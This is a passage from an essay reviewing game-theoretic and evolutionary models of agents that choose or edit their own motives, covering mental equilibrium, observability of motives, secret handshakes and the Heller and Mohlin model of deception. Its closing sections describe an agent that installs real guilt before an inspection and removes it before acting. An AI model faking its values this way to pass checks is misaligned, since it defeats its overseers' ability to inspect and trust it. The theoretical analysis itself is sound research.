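So far, each player has either cooperated or defected with certainty. If players can also randomize, two selfish players are still in equilibrium because each still always defects, but randomizing poses more of a problem for reciprocators.

One problem is that two reciprocators with a guilt of 3 now have a third equilibrium, in which each cooperates half the time and they average 2.25. The bigger problem is that one of them might do better with different motives. Suppose B drops its guilt and makes itself indifferent to what happens, and is therefore willing to cooperate 60 percent of the time. For A, cooperating is now worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and defecting is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. A keeps cooperating, and B averages 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8.

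It's unclear how seriously to take this, because B is indifferent between staying at 60 percent and leaving it, and if B fell below 50 percent, A would start defecting. Still, *Mental Equilibrium and Rational Emotions* (2012), an earlier draft by the same three researchers, includes a definition that allows random play, and B's switch is profitable under that definition.

A can protect itself by feeling less guilt. If its guilt is exactly 2, A values defecting against a cooperator the same as cooperating with one. Any chance that B will defect then makes A prefer to defect, so B can't gain by defecting occasionally.

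An A like this treats 3 and 5 as equally good. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (Halpern, Heller and Winter, 2022) studies players who can change their preferences only in this way, by lumping neighboring payoffs together. Such a player never prefers less to more. In the paper's example, mutual cooperation gives each player 10 and exploiting a cooperator gives 11. Two players can sustain cooperation if both treat all payoffs of 10 or more as equally good.

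But this kind of cooperation needs complete trust. If A thinks B will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p to A and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p), so defecting is better even when p is 99 percent. Stronger guilt can keep A cooperating despite some doubt, but it also lets B get away with some cheating.

This trade-off helps explain an older result. *A General Game-Theoretic Model of Preference Adaptations in Problematic Social Situations* (Raub, 1990) analyzes a "preference adaptation game" in which any number of players choose how to rank the outcomes of a social dilemma. One option is a generalized version of the preferences in economist Amartya Sen's Assurance Game, where each player most wants everyone to cooperate but would rather defect than be the only cooperator. A reciprocator with a guilt of 3 has the two-player version of these preferences. Raub showed that, under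 rather general conditions, everyone choosing these preferences is an ε-equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain more than a small amount, ε, by choosing differently.

Randomizing is one way B can make a small gain like this. If A has a guilt of g, it will keep cooperating as long as B cooperates with a probability above 1/(g − 1). By cheating almost as often as this allows, B can get nearly 2(g − 2)/(g − 1) more than the 3 it would get from honest cooperation. That is 1 unit if A's guilt is 3, but only about 0.18 if A's guilt is 2.1. When A's guilt is only slightly above 2, A tolerates little cheating, so B gains little from it. B won't edit its motives if the editing itself lowers its payoff by more than this gain.

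### Larger groups

With four or more players who don't randomize, every outcome is a mental equilibrium under the original definition. To prove this, Winter and colleagues pick any outcome, however bad, and give all the players utility functions that make them perfectly happy with it. At any other outcome, the odd-numbered players are unhappy if an odd number of players have departed from the chosen outcome, and the even-numbered players are unhappy if an even number have. An unhappy player can always become happy by changing its own action, but this makes others unhappy.

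Suppose one player edits its motives to get a better outcome. The others can't settle on any new outcome, so the edited game has no equilibrium except possibly the old one. Under the definition, an edit is profitable only if it leads to a better equilibrium, so this one isn't profitable, even if the player would be better off whatever the others did.

Winter and colleagues therefore also count an edit as profitable if it gives the player a dominant action with a higher payoff than before, no matter what the others do. Under this definition, in a public goods game with n players and a pot that grows by a factor of k, either nobody contributes or at least n/k players do.

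In the four-player game from the first section, each player holds 10 units and k is 1.6, so n/k is 2.5 and there must be at least three contributors. If only two contributed, each would end up with 8 but could guarantee itself 10 by becoming unwilling to contribute. If three contribute, each ends up with 12 and the free rider with 22, as before.

To sustain this, each contributor can want to contribute only if exactly two others do. If one of the three turned selfish, the other two would stop contributing, leaving the selfish player with 10. These motives discourage the three from turning selfish but give the fourth player no reason to stop free riding. The definition doesn't determine who gets to free ride, and if everyone wants to, the group may end up with no contributors.

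### Editing together

Two selfish players can't gain by editing their motives alone, but they could by editing them together. Winter and colleagues call an outcome a "strong mental equilibrium" if no group of players could jointly change their motives to give every member a higher payoff. There must also be no joint change in the players' actions that every member of a group would prefer, given their chosen motives. Mutual defection doesn't qualify, because both players could become reciprocators and raise their payoffs from 1 to 3. Mutual cooperation is the only outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma that does.

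In practice, the players would have to agree on their edits and then carry them out. Reciprocity makes this easier because going first is safer. If A becomes a reciprocator first and B breaks the agreement, A sees that B is still selfish, defects, and gets the same 1 as before. If they had agreed to become altruists, whoever went first would have risked getting 0. After both become reciprocators, they still have to trust each other enough to cooperate.

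### When motives are hard to see

All of this depends on players seeing each other's motives. Suppose instead that each player secretly chooses its motives and its action at the same time. A's motives then can't influence B's action, so guilt can lower A's payoff but can't raise it, as the previous section showed. Choosing a motive in secret has the same effect on payoffs as choosing an action, so the players are back in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma and both defect. Winter and colleagues point out that in any game, only the ordinary Nash equilibria remain when players can't observe each other's motives.

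They also study players who see each other's motives imperfectly. Each player chooses to be selfish or a reciprocator, then gets a signal about the other's choice that is right with probability p. A reciprocator cooperates if the signal indicates another reciprocator, and a selfish player always defects.

Two reciprocators sometimes misread each other, so with the payoffs used here they average 1 + 3p − p² each, where p is the probability that a signal is right. A selfish player facing a reciprocator averages 5 − 4p. If signals are right 80 percent of the time, a reciprocator that turned selfish would drop from 2.76 to 1.80, so it does better to stay a reciprocator. At 60 percent it would rise from 2.44 to 2.60, and cooperation would break down. The two choices give equal payoffs at about 63 percent.

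Mistakes also remove one of the ties in the table. The first player to become a reciprocator will sometimes mistake a selfish player for another reciprocator, so it now averages only p against selfish players, less than the 1 it would get by staying selfish.

Winter and colleagues use this model to explain behavior on the television show *Split or Steal*, where two contestants talk for 30 seconds and then secretly choose whether to share a jackpot or try to take it all. On the American version, *Friend or Foe*, researchers found that contestants' choices tended to match. Using their own payoffs and signals that are right 80 percent of the time, Winter and colleagues found an equilibrium in which each player becomes a reciprocator about half the time. Both players cooperate in about 17 percent of games, compared with 7 percent if their choices were unrelated. (The table in their paper swaps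 the figures for mutual cooperation and mutual defection.)

The model fits the pattern, but the pattern isn't good evidence that the contestants chose their motives. If some people are born reciprocators and can partly recognize one another, their choices would fit the same pattern.

### Other assumptions that matter

The results depend a lot on players being free to choose any motive. If players could only be selfish or altruistic, cooperation would not be an equilibrium. The 2012 draft also covers the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. When players can choose any utility function, every division can be an equilibrium.

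The draft then limits the players to choosing how much they dislike inequality, which leaves only one possible division of the money. If the strongest weight the second player can put on being behind is α, that player gets α/(1 + 2α) of the money, which is a third if α is 1 and close to half if α is very large. The second player does best by being as resentful as possible, because a resentful player will reject low offers. An agent with more freedom to edit itself could therefore get a better deal by making itself harder to please.

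The model also assumes that players play an equilibrium given the motives they have chosen. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* finds that dropping this assumption in evolutionary models can undermine the case for caring about others' payoffs.

A further assumption is that the material payoffs stay the same whatever motives the players choose. In another example from the 2012 draft, an employer pays two workers a bonus if their joint project succeeds. Working costs each of them c and ensures that their part succeeds; if they shirk, it succeeds with probability α. Selfish workers need a bonus of c/(1 − α) before both are willing to work. Reciprocators, who want to work if and only if the other does, need only c/(1 − α²). If α is one half, the employer can cut the bonus from 2c to about 1.33c. At that bonus, the workers are no better off than if both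 had shirked, so the employer keeps the whole gain from their greater cooperation.

Finally, the players choose their motives only once. Winter and colleagues also considered games where players take turns, see every move, and can choose their motives again at every turn. The outcomes are then the same as for selfish players who look ahead. If B moved first in the Prisoner's Dilemma, A would drop its guilt once B had cooperated, and B, foreseeing this, would defect. Caring about B wouldn't stop A from doing this, because players in this model choose every motive for their own material payoff.

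Winter and colleagues suggest an intermediate model in which players have to keep a motive for a fixed number of rounds, but they don't analyze it. They also suggest that a social norm might be a single motive that people apply to many similar games, including some where a different motive would give them a higher payoff. On this view, the norm works as a commitment partly because people can't freely change their motives from one game to the next. Agents that could edit themselves between games would lose that advantage, unless something else made their motives last.

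## How visible motives must be for cooperation to survive selection

Winter and colleagues' players work out in advance what each motive would earn them. Motives can also spread without foresight, because agents copy the motives of those who do better or because those who do better leave more offspring. Cooperation then has to withstand any newcomer with different motives, and observability, or how often agents see each other's true motives, largely determines whether it can.

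### Motives that spread by what they earn

Economists usually study this question with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed in 1992. As Alger and Weibull (2018) explain in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, individuals in this approach inherit motives, by genes or by culture, rather than the strategies they inherit in ordinary evolutionary game theory. They then choose whatever best satisfies those motives. Their choices earn them material payoffs, and the motives that earn more become more common.

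Selection can favor cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma if agents can see each other's motives. When strategies evolve, defectors always earn more than cooperators. Suppose instead that motives evolve and are visible to everyone. A share x of the population are reciprocators, who cooperate only with each other, and the rest are selfish. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A selfish agent always gets 1, because reciprocators recognize it and defect, as do other selfish agents. A reciprocator gets 3 with other reciprocators and 1 with selfish agents, which averages 1 + 2x. Reciprocators therefore earn more, however few of them there are.

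A motive can survive selection even if it makes an agent do things that no longer help it. Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, found that an urge to retaliate can evolve even though the retaliation comes too late to prevent the damage.

If nobody can see anyone's motives, reciprocators with a guilt of 3 will cooperate with strangers as long as they expect more than half of them to cooperate. While reciprocators cooperate, selfish agents earn more by exploiting them, so selfishness spreads. Once reciprocators are down to half the population, they stop cooperating and everyone gets 1. Selection then no longer favors either motive, so half the population may still be prone to guilt about betraying cooperators, even though nobody cooperates.

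*Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) reviews more general results that agree with this. When motives are private, evolution favors agents that maximize only their own material payoff. Alger and Weibull add that this holds only if the population is large and well mixed, so that agents with a rare motive almost never meet each other.

### When selection and choice give different answers

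The calculations above assume only that some process makes higher-earning motives more common. Imitation or deliberate choice could do this as well as genetic inheritance. A motive that resists every rare newcomer must be a best reply to itself, and the same condition would apply if two players chose their motives based on material payoff.

*Indirect Evolution Versus Strategic Delegation* (Dufwenberg and Güth, 1997) seems at first to contradict this. It studies a market with two sellers, each of whom might care about sales volume as well as profit. If this concern evolves and the sellers can see it in each other, it survives. A seller who is known to care about sales will sell more, which makes the rival cut back. With the cost parameter set to 1, each seller ends up selling about 9 percent more than a pure profit maximizer would. Both also earn about 7 percent less, before fixed costs, because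 both care about sales and so neither gains an advantage over the other.

In a second version, the owners hire agents and deliberately design their incentives. The sellers then sell exactly what ordinary profit maximizers would.

The difference comes from how the hired agents are paid, though, not from foresight. They earn a fixed amount for each unit they sell and bear the production costs, so they have no reason to care how much the rival sells. An owner therefore can't make the rival's agent cut back by giving its own agent a stronger incentive. If the owners could have edited their own concern for sales in full view of each other, they would have settled on the same concern that evolves.

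Other differences between selection and editing matter more for cooperative norms. Selection depends only on material payoff, but a reciprocator that cares about not betraying anyone can see that its selfish neighbor is richer and still not want to become selfish. Agents that edit their motives can also change together, while under selection a new motive has to start out rare.

Alger and Weibull note that researchers usually interpret these models as assuming that behavior adapts quickly to the motives in the population, while the motives themselves change slowly. That interpretation also doesn't fit an agent that can change its motives between being inspected and acting.

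### The secret handshake

*Evolution of Preferences* (2007), by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, gives the most general treatment of observability. Pairs of agents meet at random and play a game with a finite number of actions. An agent can have any utility function over the outcomes, even one that makes no obvious sense. With probability p it sees its partner's utility function, and otherwise it knows only how common each utility function is in the population. The agents then play an equilibrium given their utility functions and what they know.

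A configuration specifies which motives are present in the population, how common each one is, and how agents with each motive behave. It is stable if it meets two conditions. First, all the motives present earn the same average material payoff; otherwise some would spread at the expense of others. Second, if a small group with any other motive enters and the residents keep treating each other much as before, the entrants do not earn more than the residents in any resulting equilibrium.

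Dekel and colleagues found that when motives are fully visible, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other strategy would give two players more if both used it. When motives are completely hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, and every strict equilibrium (one where any player who deviates does worse) is stable. When players don't randomize, these results largely hold under small changes in visibility. The exception is that an inefficient strict equilibrium, which is stable when motives are completely hidden, may become unstable if there is any chance of seeing them.

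The secret handshake argument, named after a 1990 paper by Arthur Robson, shows how cooperation can spread in a selfish population when motives are visible. Suppose the residents all defect and each get a payoff of 1. A few entrants arrive who are indifferent between all outcomes. Any action is a best reply for them, so they can defect against residents and cooperate with each other. Residents defect against everyone, so entrants get 1 when they meet a resident and 3 when they meet another entrant. If entrants make up a share e of the population, they average 1 + 2e while residents average 1, so the entrants spread.

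This works against any inefficient outcome, because the entrants can copy what the residents do and arrange something better among themselves. It fails against an efficient population because no better outcome is available.

The handshake works even if agents rarely see each other's motives. Suppose entrants cooperate only when they recognize one of their own, which each does with probability p, and otherwise defect. Two of them then average 1 + 3p − p², like the previous section's reciprocators with noisy signals. For any p above zero, this exceeds the payoff of 1 from mutual defection. A 1 percent chance of recognition gives about 1.03, which is enough to invade. Mutual defection is therefore stable in this dilemma only when motives are completely hidden.

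But the handshake doesn't make cooperation stable by itself. Agents who are indifferent to everything have no more reason to punish a selfish newcomer than to cooperate with it. The population needs motives that rule out cooperating with selfish newcomers.

At full observability, a guilt of exactly 2 keeps cooperation stable, because agents with that guilt cooperate only if their partner is certain to cooperate. An entrant that ever cheats them gets at most 1, and one that never cheats them gets at most 3. Entrants can't average more than 3 with each other either.

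Full cooperation would not be stable if the temptation payoff were above 6. Two players who each cooperated some of the time would then average more than 3, so full cooperation would no longer be efficient and a handshake could destabilize it. The efficient mixture would not be stable either. Residents are willing to mix only if they are indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so there is also an equilibrium in which they always cooperate with an entrant that plays the same mixture, and the entrant earns more than they do. A population with a single motive would therefore have no stable outcome.

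### Why half is the threshold

With the usual payoffs, cooperation has a different problem when motives are only partly visible. Suppose everyone is a reciprocator and cooperates unless they see that their partner is selfish. A selfish entrant gets P when its partner sees its motives and T when the partner doesn't, for an average of pP + (1 − p)T. Reciprocators get R from each other. The entrant therefore gains nothing if

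p ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator of this fraction is what an unseen cheater gains over a cooperator, and the denominator is what a cheater loses by being seen. A bigger temptation to cheat raises the threshold, and a bigger reward for cooperating lowers it.

The threshold was higher, about 63 percent, in the previous section's model with noisy signals, because a wrong signal made reciprocators mistake each other for selfish players and lose some cooperation among themselves. In this section's model, a reciprocator that fails to see its partner's motives learns nothing about them and cooperates anyway.

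Reciprocators could instead cooperate only when they see that their partner is also a reciprocator. A selfish entrant would then always get a payoff of 1, however low p was, but the reciprocators would also lose a lot of cooperation with each other.

| Observability | Selfish entrant among trusting reciprocators | Trusting reciprocators | Suspicious reciprocators |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 5 | 3 | 1 |
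| 25% | 4 | 3 | 1.69 |
| 50% | 3 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 75% | 2 | 3 | 2.69 |
| 100% | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Suspicious reciprocators also need a stronger conscience to cooperate. When one recognizes another, it knows that the other will cooperate only if the recognition is mutual. At 25 percent observability, it will take that risk only if its guilt is above 5.

The threshold of one half comes from a simplified model that compares reciprocators with a single selfish entrant. If selfish agents make up a share e of the population, trusting reciprocators also lose by cooperating with the ones they fail to spot, and they keep their advantage only if p is above (2 − e)/(4 − 3e). At 52 percent observability, for example, they can resist selfish agents only while those agents make up less than about 14 percent of the population. That limit could matter a great deal if many agents can make the same edit at once.

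The simplified model also leaves out agents that cheat only occasionally. When p is below 1, a guilt of exactly 2 is no longer enough, because even a tiny share of selfish agents would make reciprocators defect against every partner whose motives they can't see. Reciprocators with stronger guilt accept some risk of meeting a selfish partner, but this lets other agents cheat occasionally. If reciprocators will cooperate with strangers when 10 percent of those strangers are selfish, an entrant that is indifferent to everything can defect nearly 10 percent of the time and average a payoff of almost 3.2.

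Even that small gain makes cooperation unstable by Dekel and colleagues' strict test. So an observability of at least one half is necessary for full cooperation in this dilemma. It keeps out agents that always defect, but not every cheat, and it doesn't help if agents can fake the motives that others see.

### When visible motives make things worse

Visibility helps cooperation here because agents have a reason to cooperate with someone they can see is motivated to reciprocate. In other games, seeing an agent's motive can give others a reason to back down.

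Alger's example is fishing in a shared lake, where one person's fishing lowers the return on the other's effort. Two selfish fishers each put in 4 units of effort and get a payoff of 16. If one of them is instead spiteful and counts half of the other's payoff as a loss, the spiteful fisher puts in 4.52 units. The selfish one expects this and cuts back to 3.87. The spiteful fisher then gets 16.02 and the selfish one 14.98, so spite can invade.

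If agents can differ only in how much weight they put on the other's payoff, the stable weight in this lake is −0.2. Once everyone has it, they overfish and get about 15.6 each, less than they would get if they had all stayed selfish or if their motives were hidden.

The result reverses when each person's effort makes the other's more productive, as in teamwork. If this effect is equally strong, the stable weight is +⅓, and both do better than selfish agents would. Economists call efforts strategic substitutes in the first case and strategic complements in the second.

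Spite survives in the lake example because the model leaves out agents who would overfish alongside the spiteful residents but fish moderately with each other. If agents could have any motive, Dekel and colleagues' efficiency result would rule out the spiteful outcome.

A limited range of motives can also block cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, Salahshour and Couzin (2025) simulated 10,000 agents who could see each other's motives perfectly. Each agent gave a weight δ between 0 and 1 to its partner's payoff and 1 − δ to its own, then played an equilibrium. Agents with higher material payoffs had more offspring, which inherited the weight with occasional mutations.

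An agent in this model won't exploit a cooperator if δ is above (T − R)/(T − S), and it will defect against a defector if δ is below (P − S)/(T − S). With the payoffs used here, no value of δ satisfies both conditions, which is also why moderate altruism failed earlier. Conditional cooperators therefore cannot exist, and selfish agents take over even though everyone's motives are visible. An agent that could feel guilt specifically about betraying cooperators could cooperate with them and still defect against defectors.

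Conditional cooperators become possible when R + P is greater than T + S, which here means raising R above 4. Cooperation then evolves in the simulations but isn't stable. Unconditional cooperators do slightly better than conditional ones, who sometimes fail to cooperate with each other. As unconditional cooperators spread, defectors multiply because they have more agents to exploit. Conditional cooperators then recover by refusing to cooperate with defectors. The paper's abstract says altruistic rationality solves all the known strategic problems of two-person, two-strategy games. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the results support only the narrower conclusion that cooperation can evolve if the temptation to defect is weak enough, and that it then repeatedly rises and falls.

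A population may also split. Cheikbossian and Peña (2026), in *Evolutionary branching of social preferences in a public good provision game*, model groups whose members know each other's motives and choose how much effort to put into a shared project. Each member places a positive or negative weight on the others' payoffs, and these weights spread through social learning that favors the weights of higher earners. The model can vary how easily one member's effort replaces another's.

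When efforts complement each other strongly, the whole population evolves to care about others. In one simulation with groups of two, the weight members put on each other's payoffs settled near 0.17. It settled at −0.25 when their efforts were easier to replace. A malevolent member does well in this second kind of group for much the same reason as the spiteful fisher. It holds back effort, and its partner makes up part of the difference.

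When efforts were even easier to replace, the population first moved toward a weight of about −0.67 and then split into distinct clusters, which biologists call evolutionary branching. Small changes lead the population to a certain trait value, but once it is there, agents with slightly higher or lower values do better than the majority.

These clusters form around a malevolent value, so they are not a friendly camp and a hostile one. Cheikbossian and Peña establish only that the clusters differ and coexist in the simulations, not how the split develops in the long run. The split is less likely in larger groups, because one member's motives have less influence on what the rest of the group does. In one comparison, groups of two branched while groups of four stayed together at a value of about −0.20.

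### Agents that ignore each other's motives

In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, Anthony DiGiovanni, Nicolas Macé and Jesse Clifton object to the assumption that agents always play an equilibrium given their motives, because others can exploit an agent that always responds to their motives.

The spiteful fisher, for instance, gains only because the selfish one responds by fishing less. If the other fisher always put in 4 units, no matter who else was on the lake, the spiteful fisher would put in 4.5 and bring in 15.75, less than the 16 it would have gotten by being selfish.

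DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore add agents that commit to a fixed action and ignore their partner's motives. They prove that in a class of games including this one, the motives that were stable before now do only as well as some newcomers. A population that always plays the ordinary selfish equilibrium is stable in the same weak sense, so the theory no longer predicts that agents will care about each other's payoffs.

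Thinking also uses resources, and this breaks the tie. If working out a best response takes even slightly more resources than following a fixed rule, then in a single game only the fixed rule of playing the selfish equilibrium survives. The proof requires a unique equilibrium for every pair of motives, which the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't always have, but the resources used for thinking would plausibly hurt reciprocators there too. An agent that always cooperates gets the same payoff of 3 from reciprocators without using resources to check their motives. It would spread among them until there were enough unconditional cooperators for selfish agents to exploit.

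Penalties for complexity also weaken the secret handshake. An agent that defects against outsiders and cooperates with its own kind has to tell them apart, so DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that it incurs a larger penalty than an agent with a fixed action. When such agents are rare, they almost never meet each other and can't offset the penalty. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with visible motives, if handshakers are a share e of the population, each gains an average of 2e from cooperating with the others. If the handshake lowers each one's payoff by 0.02, they can invade only once they make up more than 1 percent of the population. A few scattered mutants would therefore fail, but a group of agents that edited themselves together might succeed.

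The argument so far makes cooperation look less likely, but agents usually play more than one game. A fixed action that suits one game may be wrong for the next, and learning a separate rule for each takes extra effort. An agent with a single motive can use it to work out what to do in all of them. This fits well with Winter and colleagues' idea that a norm is one motive for many similar games.

DiGiovanni and colleagues tested the idea in simulations with 10 agents and two versions of the fishing game, one in which effort hurt the other player and one in which it helped. Without a penalty for each extra rule, agents mostly ended up with fixed actions and low payoffs. With a large enough penalty, they evolved a single weight on each other's payoffs and applied it to both games. A penalty this large gave the best results of any tested when at most 70 percent of the games were harmful. When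 90 percent were harmful, the agents evolved a negative, or spiteful, weight, and total payoffs were close to the lowest.

The penalty for each rule was typically 100 to 200 times the penalty for working out a best response. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that this may look unrealistic, but argue that an agent develops a general ability to reason only once, while it has to learn a new rule for every situation and recognize when to use it. It is an open question whether the same is true of software agents, which can copy a rule as easily as a motive.

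## Faked motives and the cost of deception

The calculations in the last section treat observability as fixed, but agents have reasons to change it. A cooperative motive benefits an agent only because others respond to it, and they will respond the same way to a convincing imitation.

Suppose everyone is a reciprocator with a guilt of 3 and cooperates with anyone who shows signs of guilt. Then a few mimics arrive who show the same signs but feel no guilt. A mimic gets 5 from each reciprocator and 1 from each other mimic, while a reciprocator gets 3 from each other reciprocator and 0 from each mimic. If 10 percent of the population are mimics, mimics average 4.6 and reciprocators average 2.7. Mimics earn more whatever their share of the population, so they spread until cooperation collapses, just as it does when all motives are hidden.

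### Why visibility needs an explanation

In *Recent Developments in Evolution and Economics*, the economist Larry Samuelson (2004) called the visibility of motives the main difficulty with the indirect evolutionary approach. Whenever a population's agents want something other than material payoff, a newcomer can gain by appearing to share their motives while wanting only material payoff. A proper model would therefore let signals evolve along with motives, but Samuelson warned that "all bets are off" once it does.

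Once agents that use a secret handshake to recognize other cooperators are common, an agent that gives the handshake and then defects will do even better than they do.

Whether motives are visible matters a great deal, because Alger and Weibull conclude that selection undermines pure self-interest in virtually all games if agents know each other's motives. Samuelson and Arthur Robson returned to the criticism in 2011. They wrote that economists usually justify visible motives by pointing to signals such as tightened lips or a flash of the eyes, but that evolution also produced those signals and their connection to feelings. Mimicry is common among animals, so nobody can assume it's impossible here. Frank's argument about blushing has the same gap, because it doesn't explain why people haven't evolved to blush at will.

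### A model in which agents can deceive

Heller and Mohlin (2019) took a first step toward filling the gap in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*. Each agent's type in their model consists of a utility function and a cognitive level. Level 1, the lowest, takes nothing from the agent's material payoff, and each higher level takes more. The loss could be the energy a bigger brain uses, or the practical skills an agent didn't learn because it was practicing deception.

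When two agents at different levels meet, the higher-level agent deceives the other with some probability. Agents at the same level can't deceive each other. Without deception, each agent sees the other's utility function, and they play a Nash equilibrium given those functions.

In this model, a successful deceiver sees its victim's motives and can make the victim believe anything about what the deceiver is about to do. The victim then chooses its best reply to that false belief. The only limit is that the victim never takes an action that its motives would rule out under every belief. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means nobody can trick a selfish agent into cooperating, because it prefers to defect whatever the other player does. A reciprocator is easier to trick because it cooperates once it is convinced that the deceiver will too, and it gets 0 when the deceiver defects.

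Heller and Mohlin define a stable population much as Dekel and colleagues do, except that newcomers can have any mix of motives and levels. An outcome is efficient if it maximizes the two players' total material payoff. Here the maximum is 6, which the players get from mutual cooperation.

Their first theorem shows that in a stable population, the agents with the highest cognitive level must play efficiently when they meet each other. Otherwise, newcomers at the same level could invade with a secret handshake. The theorem also shows that these top agents get as much material payoff as they can from anyone they deceive, and that no lower-level agent gets more than the efficient payoff from them.

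The second theorem extends efficiency to every match between agents in a stable population. The handshake argument explains why agents must play efficiently with their own type. Different types must also play efficiently with each other. Suppose two types at the same level get 3 when matched with their own type but only 1 when matched with the other. If they are equally common, both average 2. If one grows to 51 percent of the population, it averages 2.02 and the other 1.98, so the larger type keeps growing and the mixture is unstable.

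A population therefore can't settle on mutual defection, even if deception is cheap and easy. But it might not settle on anything.

### When cooperation survives

Whether cooperation is stable depends on two numbers. One is what an agent gains by defecting against a cooperator, which is T − R = 5 − 3 = 2. The other is the effective cost of deception. To find it, take each level n above 1 and divide its cost, kₙ, by its probability of deceiving an agent at level 1, qₙ. The effective cost is the lowest of these ratios:

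c = min (kₙ / qₙ).

Heller and Mohlin proved that an efficient outcome is stable if and only if the gain from deviating is no larger than c.

Suppose the residents are all at level 1 and cooperate with each other, so each gets 3. A newcomer at a higher level gets 5 when it deceives a resident, which happens with probability q, and at most 3 when it doesn't. After subtracting k for its level, it averages at most 5q + 3(1 − q) − k, or 3 + 2q − k. It can therefore do better than the residents only if k/q is below 2.

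| Cost of the level | Chance of deceiving a resident | Cost divided by chance | Deceiver's average | Residents' average |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 20% | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 1.2 | 80% | 1.5 | 3.4 | 3 |

If the only higher level has a cost of 0.5, cooperation holds when that level works 20 percent of the time but fails when it works half the time. The formula takes the lowest ratio because, as the last row shows, a population that is safe from the deceivers in the first row can still fall to more effective ones whose costs are more than twice as high.

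The residents in the proof are, in effect, reciprocators with a guilt of exactly 2. The deceiver is indifferent to everything, so when its deception fails and the residents see its motives, it can cooperate and still get 3. A selfish deceiver would get only 1 in those matches, because residents defect against anyone they can see is selfish. With a deception cost of 0.5 and a 50 percent chance of success, a selfish deceiver would average 2.5, and cooperation would survive. Evolution might rarely produce indifferent deceivers, but an agent that could choose its own motives could choose to be indifferent.

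The full result has several side conditions:

- The population is very large, and agents meet at random.
- The game is "generic," meaning that different outcomes give a player different payoffs and have different totals.
- Players have a punishment action, which holds an opponent below the efficient payoff whatever the opponent does. Defecting does this here, because it leaves the other player with at most 1.
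- The proofs use at least three actions, although adding a third that is worse than the other two is enough to cover the Prisoner's Dilemma.

If the effective cost is below 2, the Prisoner's Dilemma has no stable state, because the handshake destabilizes defection and deceivers destabilize cooperation. Heller and Mohlin suspect that such a population would cycle forever between naive cooperation and a mixture of levels with less efficient behavior, but they didn't prove it.

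A more troubling assumption is that agents see each other's motives perfectly in matches without deception. In an extension, Heller and Mohlin let each agent see the other's motives only with some probability between 0 and 1. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is then unstable, however high the cost of deception. This fits the last section's result that partial observability can keep out constant defectors but not every occasional cheat. Raising the cost of deception helps only against agents that need to deceive, and an occasional cheat can instead rely on partners who didn't see its motives.

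Other assumptions favor the deceivers. In the model, deceivers know when a deception has worked, and their victims never learn from experience. Heller and Mohlin defend the second assumption by arguing that each deceiver tells a different story, so no victim hears enough similar stories to learn which are false. That seems reasonable for people, but less so for software agents that are copies of one another. If a thousand copies told the same lie, victims who shared their experiences could learn to recognize it.

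### Paying to detect deception

In this model, a higher cognitive level both helps an agent deceive others and protects it from deception. Yet in a stable cooperative population everyone stays at level 1. If all the residents were at level 2, a level 1 agent that always cooperated would still get a payoff of 3 from them, without the payoff reduction that comes with the higher level. It would free ride on their vigilance, much as a second-order free rider leaves punishment to others.

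Heller and Mohlin avoid this problem in a variant where an agent's motives can depend on its partner's type. Residents can then refuse to cooperate with anyone below their own level, which leaves the free rider with a payoff of 1. Cooperation yields 3, so each resident can give up almost 2 for vigilance and still do better than the free rider. A deceiver must now exceed the residents' level, so only the extra cost of doing so counts against it.

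Suppose level 2 costs 0.5, and the best way to deceive agents at level 2 is to use level 3, which costs 1.5 and works 40 percent of the time. The effective cost of deception is then (1.5 − 0.5)/0.4 = 2.5. Cooperation holds, although each agent's payoff is 2.5 after subtracting the cost of protection.

Deception can also leave everyone worse off. In a version of rock-paper-scissors that Heller and Mohlin analyze, a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Players at level 2 can deceive players at level 1 and always beat them, but being at level 2 lowers a player's payoff by 1. A population with 90 percent of its members at level 2 can be stable, and everyone in it averages −0.9, compared with 0 if nobody had learned to deceive.

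### How editing changes the calculation

Heller and Mohlin's agents inherit or imitate their types and don't edit them between meeting a partner and acting. Their formula suggests that such editing wouldn't change the gain of 2, because that is a difference in material payoff, but could change the cost of deception and its chance of success. Editing would also give selfish agents an alternative to deceiving anyone.

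A selfish agent that lives among reciprocators and can't change what it wants gets 1 if it is honest. If it gives up 0.5 for a 20 percent chance of deceiving each partner, it averages 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.3, so faking is worthwhile even though the agent would do much better as a sincere reciprocator. If it could install real guilt, it would get 3 minus whatever it gives up to make the edit, which beats faking as long as it gives up less than 1.7. Many agents might stop faking if sincerity were this easy to acquire.

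But if motives are easy to edit, they are also easy to display temporarily. With a hidden switch, the agent could install real guilt before an inspection and remove it before acting. This needs no skill at lying, so the deception might work almost every time, and it takes only two edits per partner. If each edit reduces the agent's payoff by 0.1, deceiving a partner reduces it by about 0.2, a tenth of what the agent gains. Cooperation would be safe from this trick only if each edit reduced the payoff by at least 1.

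A sincere agent edits its motives only once, while an agent that switches back and forth edits them twice per partner. With ten partners and a deduction of 1.2 per edit, the sincere agent ends up with 30 − 1.2 = 28.8 and the switcher with 50 − 24 = 26. If the deduction is 0.1, the sincere agent gets 29.9 and the switcher 48. Very small deductions therefore help the switcher more, unless partners can detect the second edit.

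### When the stated values are not the whole motive

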